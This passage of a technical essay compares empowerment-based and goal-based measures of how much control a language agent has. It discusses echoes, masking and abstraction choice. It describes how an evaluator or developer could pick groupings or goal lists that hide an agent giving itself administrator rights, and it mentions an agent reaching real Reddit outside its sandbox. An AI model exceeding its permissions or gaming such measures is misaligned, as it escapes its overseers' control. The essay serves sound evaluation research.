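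Song and colleagues reworded the state descriptions in their two games without changing the states themselves. EELMA's average barely changed in Gridworld but collapsed in the Tower of Hanoi. Applying this check to web pages and tool replies is still a proposal. It would miss X's echoes, because a rewriter told to preserve the facts would probably keep the quoted calls too. A changed score is also ambiguous unless someone confirms that the rewriting kept all the information about the state.

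Masking the agent's own words is also a proposal, since Song and colleagues report no scores with those words removed. A previous-action field is easy to delete. Quoted commands are harder to mask because some of the quoted text, like the file name in "Deleted budget.txt", also reports a real effect. Masking also misses echoes that don't repeat the agent's words, such as error codes.

A poorly designed mask can introduce an echo of the agent's command into replies that had none. Suppose every reply in the locked room is "Locked exits: north, south, east, west", which gives a raw-text score of 0 bits. A script that blanks out whatever direction the agent typed leaves a gap in a different place for each of the four commands, and the score rises to 2 bits. Masking fixed parts of a reply, such as the quoted portion of an error message, is safer than searching for the agent's words.

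Tsiokos treats every empowerment figure as relative to a chosen output variable and time horizon. Klyubin and colleagues calculated their grid-world scores both with a sensor that detected the box and with one that didn't. One proposal is to choose several state abstractions beforehand and report a language agent's score under each. If X scored higher on raw text and Y scored higher on permissions, the evaluator should report the reversal, since an average would hide it.

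This check misses any variable that nobody thought to list. Before the WebArena experiments, an evaluator might reasonably have listed only the records of the sandboxed sites. Qwen's visits to the real Reddit would then have counted as no change. As a precaution, evaluators can log every contact with anything outside the listed variables and have a person review it separately.

### Picking the abstraction that makes an agent look safe

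An evaluator who is free to choose the abstraction can also hide control. Y's four results can be grouped in 15 ways, which give scores of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.81 or 0 bits. The evaluator could try all 15, publish the lowest score and report 0 bits without falsifying anything. A rule against putting all four results in one group would raise the lowest possible score only to 0.81 bits.

A developer can hide more by choosing a plausible description of the states than by reporting a suspiciously low score. Suppose a developer reports Y's control over "customer orders". Cancelling and refunding have different results and the two permission changes don't affect orders, so the score is 1.5 bits, the same as for permissions. A reader couldn't tell from this score that Y also gave itself administrator rights. A company that wanted to advertise a capable agent would instead want its control to look large,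 and could report the raw-text score.

Fixing the abstraction in advance prevents an evaluator from trying all 15 groupings on the final results. It helps little if the developer, knowing from internal tests that the agent changes permissions, leaves them off the list. It would be better for someone without a stake in the result to write the list, and for the developer to release records of the system before and after each action so others can regroup them.

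The evaluator could also publish the score for the finest grouping available alongside the score for the chosen one. The difference between the two scores is the information about the agent's actions that the chosen grouping removed. A large difference gives readers a reason to ask what the evaluator merged, but it doesn't prove concealment, since for X it would consist entirely of echoes.

### From states to goals

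Another approach is to measure power by the goals an agent could attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose such a measure for the people an AI system is supposed to help. They object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals. They represent a goal g as the set of states in which it is fulfilled. C(g) is the probability that a person who pursues g will attain it, discounted for delay, and the person's power is

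log₂ of the sum over goals of C(g)^ζ.

Because the exponent ζ is greater than 1, reliable success counts for more than a larger number of gambles. With ζ = 2, the preferred value, being able to attain any of four goals with certainty gives 2 bits, while a 50% chance of attaining each gives 0 bits, the same as being able to attain only one goal with certainty.

Their measure is for humans, but we can adapt it to X and Y. We could use three goals: having administrator rights, having lost the right to edit orders, and having unchanged permissions. If we ignore delay and Y succeeds at whichever goal somebody assigns it, its power is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If X can only produce errors, it attains only the goal of unchanged permissions and has 0 bits. Y's habits don't affect this result, so an agent that always took administrator rights when left to itself would no longer score 0. But somebody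 has to write the goals and estimate how well the agent can pursue each one, which is the work that Song and colleagues hoped to avoid.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) includes an example in which considering a person's goals reverses the ranking of two assistants by empowerment. The person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant gives the person a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits, but no goal is attainable. The other assistant lets the person attain any of the four goals, but empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. Masking echoes wouldn't correct the ranking by empowerment, because the switches actually change the state.

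They also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was also a goal, so there were no irrelevant switches. Even under these favourable conditions, the ranking of states by empowerment agreed only weakly with their ranking by a quantity that increases with goal-based power. The rank correlation within each environment averaged 0.58.

In a second example, a person has two possible goals, and an interface gives the intended result 90% of the time. If someone swaps the results, the person never attains the intended goal, but the outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about the goal. In such a case, attainment can be less useful than information to an evaluator worried about damage. If someone swapped Y's commands for gaining and giving up rights, and Y didn't notice, Y would fail at both goals. Its commands would still change the permissions, but a score based only on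 success wouldn't reflect that.

An evaluator who uses goals must still decide which differences count. If the evaluator adds eight goals to the permissions list, each met when a particular error message appears, X's power rises from 0 to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, but a single goal that every state fulfils would meet this requirement and give every agent 0 bits. At the other extreme, they prove that if each final state is its own goal, ζ is 1 and the person is fully rational, then power in a simple one-step choice is at least as large as empowerment, so very detailed states can inflate this measure too.

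Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their results hold only relative to the chosen list of goals, and that a robot trained to maximise goal-based power could game that choice. A developer could do so too. If the goals concern only orders, Y's power is again about 1.58 bits, which leaves out its administrator rights. Still, a list of goals in plain language is easier to inspect than the distinctions inside a trained text encoder, because a non-specialist can notice that "the agent has administrator rights" is missing from the list.
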